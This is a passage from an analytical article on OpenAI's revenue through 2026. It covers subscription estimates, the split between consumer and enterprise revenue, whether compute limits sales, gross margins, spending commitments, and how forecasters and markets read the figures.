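The calculation treats every payer as a Plus subscriber. Each 1% of payers on Pro would add about $0.76 billion a year. If 5% had been on Pro, consumer subscriptions alone would have come to $12.2 billion, more than OpenAI's entire run-rate that month, so the real proportion must have been well below 5%, at least at list prices. Discounts and lower prices in some countries would reduce the total. The estimate is good enough to show that consumer subscriptions made up most of OpenAI's revenue in mid-2025, but too rough to give their share to within a few percentage points.

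A second count gives a similar result. OpenAI reported over 50 million subscribers in March 2026. At $20 a month each, they would bring in at least $12 billion a year, half of the $24 billion a year implied by the company's statement that it was earning $2 billion a month. This comparison is rougher because OpenAI did not say which plans it was counting.

### Consumer and enterprise are different categories from subscription and API

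When a company buys ChatGPT subscriptions for its staff, the money counts as ChatGPT revenue if revenue is split between ChatGPT and other products. If the split is between consumer and enterprise, it counts as enterprise revenue, along with most API revenue.

| Customer pays for | By product | By customer |
|---|---|---|
| Plus or Pro | ChatGPT | Consumer |
| ChatGPT accounts for staff | ChatGPT | Enterprise |
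| API use by a business | API | Enterprise |

Enterprise revenue may well have grown as a share of the total in 2025, but comparing the 2024 forecast with the best-sourced split for the end of 2025 can't establish that, because the two splits treat business subscriptions to ChatGPT differently. The later split comes from Friar, who told shareholders in August 2026, "We entered the year at 60-40", with consumer revenue as the larger part. That puts enterprise revenue at 40%. The corresponding 27% in the 2024 forecast leaves out business subscriptions to ChatGPT. If those had brought in just under $0.5 billion of ChatGPT's $2.7 billion, enterprise revenue would already have been 40% of the total in 2024.

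Friar's split also describes the start of 2026, so it fits the year-end run-rate of $21.4 billion. That gives about $12.8 billion for consumers and $8.6 billion for enterprise. Applying the split to the $13.07 billion booked over 2025 assumes the proportions stayed the same all year. Based on the July payer count, the consumer share may have been somewhat larger then, but the uncertainty about prices is large enough to account for the difference.

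OpenAI's first figure for 2026 fits Friar's account. On March 31 the company wrote that enterprise made up "more than 40%" of its revenue and was on track to equal consumer revenue by the end of the year. A week later Dresser (2026), OpenAI's chief revenue officer, repeated the figure in *The next phase of enterprise AI*. The company mentioned API traffic in the same passage as enterprise sales, which suggests that the 40% includes the API as well as business subscriptions. Total revenue was $2 billion a month, so enterprise customers were paying OpenAI more than $800 million a month.

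## Using the figures as evidence about demand for AI

OpenAI's revenue shows that many people and businesses will pay for AI at today's prices. Executives, investors and critics go much further, using the same figures to argue that sales would have been higher with more computing capacity, that growth will pay for enormous spending commitments, or that customers buy only because investors cover part of the cost.

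### Whether compute limits revenue

In January 2026 Friar compared OpenAI's run-rate with its compute, the computing capacity used to train and run its models, measured in gigawatts (GW) of power. The last column shows run-rate divided by compute again, this time using the press run-rates of $1.6 billion, $5.5 billion and $21.4 billion.

| Year | Compute | Run-rate (Friar) | Run-rate per GW (Friar) | Run-rate per GW (press) |
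|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion | $9.2 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | above $20 billion | $10.5 billion | $11.3 billion |

Friar writes that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought faster growth. This is plausible because every answer from a model uses processor time, so a company whose data centers are full has to slow its service, limit use or delay new products. If OpenAI was in that position for all three years, its sales understate demand.

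The steady $10 billion per GW is partly due to rounding, since the press figures show the ratio rising by about 40%. But even a constant ratio would not show that compute causes revenue. Any two quantities that both triple every year keep the same ratio, even if they are unrelated. A better test is whether revenue grew unusually fast in the years when compute did. Three annual figures give only two growth rates to compare, which is too few for this test because a straight line fits any two points.

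Revenue could also be driving compute. Friar writes that revenue pays for the next round of capacity, and that OpenAI has to commit to that capacity years ahead. OpenAI presumably bases those commitments on the sales it expects. Better models could also raise both revenue and compute.

Zitron reports from the audited accounts that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft in 2025 went to research and development, and $6.05 billion to cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing the product. If paying customers were waiting, OpenAI could have moved some capacity from research to serving them. It may have had good reasons not to, because this year's training produces next year's product, but in that case the limit on sales was partly OpenAI's choice.

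Direct evidence of unmet demand would include waiting lists, tighter usage limits for paying customers, and price rises that drive few of them away. The best evidence would be a jump in revenue when a data center opens, provided the opening date depended on construction rather than sales. Cahn's *AI in 2026* predicted that many data centers would fall behind schedule that year, and those delays could provide such a test. If one company's growth slowed while it waited for a late data center, and rivals with spare capacity kept growing, compute was probably the constraint.

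Friar's post offers no evidence of this kind, and she concedes that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage. Evidence from the wider chip market is mixed. In August 2026, partners at the investment firm a16z said that buyers reserve almost every GPU, the type of chip that runs AI models, before production, and that GPU prices had fallen and then recovered, according to 董, in *顶尖风投a16z*. The partners were promoting a new fund for AI infrastructure at the time. A month earlier, StrictlyVC's *OpenAI loses top exec Fidji Simo* had linked to a TechCrunch report of falling GPU prices. A chip shortage would not by itself prove strong demand for using AI, because AI companies also buy chips for training.

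The autumn 2026 plateau doesn't fit Friar's claim well, because the reported causes were a poorly received model and strong competitors, not a shortage of compute.

### Whether growth can pay for the commitments

On November 6, 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI expected to end the year with a run-rate above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years (Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*). Spread evenly, the commitments come to about $175 billion a year, almost nine times the run-rate.

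The comparison is unfair to OpenAI, because it sets eight years of bills against one year's sales. Altman expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions by 2030. Three months later the company was projecting more than $280 billion for that year, as Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, reported from an unnamed source. Starting from 2025's booked revenue, the growth needed is:

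($280 billion / $13.07 billion)^(1/5) = 1.85

OpenAI's revenue would have to grow 1.85x a year for five years, far less than the 3.5x of 2025. At 1.85x a year, revenue would be about $24 billion in 2026, $45 billion in 2027, $82 billion in 2028 and $152 billion in 2029.

OpenAI is so far well ahead of the path to $280 billion in 2030. Revenue was $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, and the third quarter's 50% growth implies about $10 billion more. If the run-rate holds at $50 billion through December, the year's total will be roughly $35 billion, and growth of 1.7x a year would then be enough to reach $280 billion. Even with no further growth in 2027, OpenAI would book more than the $45 billion the path requires that year. The later years are much harder, because annual revenue would have to rise by $128 billion in 2030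 alone, almost ten times OpenAI's total revenue in 2025.

Reaching the revenue target would not by itself justify the spending. Ghaffary's source also said that OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. That may be a cut from $1.4 trillion, or it may just cover a shorter period. Revenue on the 1.85x path adds up to about $580 billion from 2026 to 2030, so the planned spending would use up all of it, leaving nothing to pay staff. According to Sacra, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it would take in over those five years. The plan therefore depends on investors and lenders until at least 2030, even if OpenAI reaches its revenue target.

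OpenAI has money for now. Forlini cites a source who put its balance sheet at $130 billion, against an expected cash burn of $45 billion in 2026. She also relays a report that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Friar responds to worries about OpenAI's commitments by saying that it releases capital in stages, as demand appears, and negotiates flexible contracts. Outsiders can't check how much it could cancel. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the share of subscribers who leave within a year at 41%, and OpenAI has to replace them before it can grow.

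David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, had raised the same problem for the whole industry in June 2024. Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question* sets out his method:

revenue needed = Nvidia's run-rate × 2 × 2

The first doubling reflects Cahn's estimate that chips are half the cost of a data center. The second allows the companies that use the computing capacity a 50% gross margin. The result was $600 billion in required revenue. Even with generous assumptions about what the big technology companies might earn from AI, Cahn found a $500 billion shortfall. OpenAI had by far the most AI revenue, at $3.4 billion, or 0.6% of the required amount.

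OpenAI's run-rate has grown about fifteenfold since then, but the revenue needed to justify AI infrastructure spending has also grown. By July 2026 Cahn put that spending at $1.5 trillion and the required revenue at $3 trillion, according to a TechCrunch article carried by StrictlyVC. OpenAI's $40 billion run-rate that summer was 1.3% of the required revenue, more than double its earlier share, but the industry's shortfall in dollars was several times larger than before.

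Cahn was right that revenue would trail spending, but less accurate about supply. He wrote in 2024 that the GPU shortage was almost over, yet a16z was describing a shortage two years later. His calculation also can't be used to distinguish a good investment boom from a bad one. Companies pay for data centers before they sell what the data centers produce, so the gap between spending and revenue widens whenever spending accelerates, even in a boom that eventually pays off.

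### Whether customers pay less than the product costs

OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, and sales made below cost don't show how much customers would buy at a normal price. *OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024* claims that "OpenAI loses money on every single paying customer" and forecast a loss of $14.4 billion for 2025. The operating loss that year was larger, at $20.92 billion.

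| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Total costs | $12.48 billion | $34 billion |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |

(The net loss of $38.5 billion that headlines quoted also reflects a $41.55 billion change in the value of financial instruments. It has no bearing on whether ChatGPT is too cheap.)

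Gross margin, the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, shows whether OpenAI sells below cost. Total costs don't show this, because more than half of them are research, which costs the same whether or not one more person subscribes. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* calculated the margins in the table from Zitron's own figures, and they are positive and rising. Between 2024 and 2025, revenue rose by $9.4 billion and cost of revenue by less than $4.9 billion, so OpenAI kept about 48 cents of each additional dollar.

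This reply depends on where OpenAI books the cost of serving its free users, about 910 million by PitchBook's count. Zitron's report doesn't say. The Information has reported that some AI startups record part of the cost of inference, the computing that answers users' requests, as a marketing expense. This raises their gross margin but doesn't change their total loss.

OpenAI appears to book some inference costs outside cost of revenue. Sacra puts its 2025 inference costs at $8.4 billion, but its audited cost of revenue was only $7.5 billion. If both figures are right, OpenAI booked at least $0.9 billion of inference elsewhere. Sales and marketing is an obvious candidate because it grew fivefold in a year. But only $527 million of OpenAI's Microsoft expenses were in that category, so if it includes the cost of a large amount of free usage, that usage must have run on other companies' servers.

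Muppidi reports in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, against a target of 46%. A broader definition of costs can explain why the 2025 figure is below the audited 43%. Counting all $8.4 billion of inference as a cost of revenue gives 36%, and a few other costs would bring it down to 33%. PitchBook likewise includes free usage, which it estimates at $2.9 billion, in the costs behind the 33%. But a broader definition can't explain why Muppidi's 2024 margin is higher than the audited one, so it remains uncertain whether margins improved in 2025.

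The figure most favorable to OpenAI is the compute margin, which counts only the cost of serving paying users. It rose from about 35% in January 2024 to about 70% in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins*. This contradicts the claim that OpenAI loses money on every paying customer, but the margin is a poor measure of the whole business because it leaves out the cost of serving free users.

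In the worst case, all of OpenAI's 2025 sales and marketing spending was really the cost of serving free users. Cost of revenue would then rise to $13.23 billion, and gross margin would be about −1%. Revenue would still have roughly covered the cost of running the service for both paying and free users, unless OpenAI had also recorded a lot of customer usage as research.

An average can hide losses on particular customers. A flat monthly price favors people who use the product heavily. DSHR's Blog (2026) cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that a subscriber who uses just a quarter of the allowance can cost more than the subscription brings in. Cheap usage evidently wasn't enough to win business customers. The blog notes that OpenAI subsidized usage more heavily than Anthropic did, but its adoption by businesses stayed flat while Anthropic's soared.

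The objection still applies to research. The reception of GPT-6.2 suggests that OpenAI would lose customers if it stopped training new models. To cover all its 2025 costs, it would have had to charge 2.6 times as much without losing any customers, and nobody knows how many would have stayed. *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024) reports that in 2024 OpenAI planned to raise the monthly price of ChatGPT from $20 to $22 by the end of that year and to $44 within five years. The Plus plan still cost $20 in mid-2025, so the revenue figures can't show how customers would have responded to an increase.

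### What forecasters expected

Forecasters like to use revenue because it has no ceiling, unlike a test score, and because it rises only when customers spend money. OpenAI predicted its own revenue well, though it was much worse at predicting its gross margin. The September 2024 documents that Ma describes were exactly right about revenue for that year, but eight months had already passed. They forecast $11.6 billion for 2025, and the result was 13% higher. OpenAI also met Altman's later target of a run-rate above $20 billion.

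Outside forecasters were less accurate about revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which 421 people forecast the combined revenue run-rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI and expected rapid progress, but their median forecast was about half the actual figure. Their forecasts for several AI benchmarks were close.

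Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in forecasts for 2026. He scored predictions from superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, and from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

| Forecast | Expected | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, booked revenue, 2025 | $11.6 billion | $13.07 billion | Ma |
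| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, run-rate, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, run-rate, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Todd |
| Largest AI company, run-rate, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | about $65 billion (Anthropic) | Todd |

Part of the forecast error in the 2025 survey came from an outdated baseline. The survey gave respondents a combined run-rate of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's figure for August 2024, but the combined run-rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4x. Applying that growth to the correct baseline gives $22 billion, which closes about 40% of the gap between the forecast and the actual figure.

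Most of the remainder came from OpenAI's rivals. If OpenAI had grown 3.4x, it would have gone from $5.5 billion to $18.7 billion, not far below the $20 billion to $21.4 billion it reached. At the same rate, Anthropic would have gone from $0.9 billion to about $3 billion, but Anthropic and xAI together ended the year at $9 billion or more.

The wording of such questions also matters. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who placed third in the survey, predicted $17 billion. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, though she doubts this explains her error, because she had just multiplied the baseline. Her median forecast for the same three companies in December 2026 is $110 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone have probably passed that, if one adds OpenAI's net figure to Anthropic's gross one. A question about 2026 could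 therefore have two answers if it doesn't specify gross or net revenue.

Not every forecast was too low. Todd now thinks his own median forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, may be too high. Even when revenue exceeds a forecast, that doesn't confirm the forecaster's wider views about AI. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* includes the objection that rapid revenue growth is also consistent with an investment bubble, or with narrow products that are useful but don't lead to human-level AI.

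### One company's sales and the market

At the end of 2024, OpenAI accounted for 86% of the combined run-rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, so its sales were a fair guide to both companies' sales. By the summer of 2026, its share was under 40%. OpenAI's run-rate had grown about sevenfold, to $40 billion, and Anthropic's about seventyfold, to $65 billion. Reporting Anthropic's revenue on a net basis would lower its figure by a tenth at most. Anyone who judged demand by OpenAI alone would have missed more than half of the two companies' combined growth, and could easily have mistaken customers who switched to Anthropic for customers who left the market.

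Investors have treated OpenAI's figures as evidence about the whole AI industry. On October 8, 2026, when a switch to net reporting cut the reported run-rate from almost $70 billion to $50 billion, Intel fell 5.3%, AMD and Broadcom about 4% each, and Nvidia 2.9%, according to Wheatley. OpenAI had also told investors that its run-rate grew 77% in the third quarter. The market had opened lower before the report came out, so the report did not cause all of the day's losses.

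Nvidia fell 8% and CoreWeave 12% after the news on December 4 that OpenAI's run-rate, which is based on actual sales, had stalled. But Forlini points to a second cause, the Senate hearing of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the day before. Anthropic, which had gone public in November, ended roughly flat and still traded 45% above its offering price. Investors who saw OpenAI's plateau as a sign of weaker demand for AI had reason to sell Anthropic too, unless they expected it to win the customers that OpenAI was losing.
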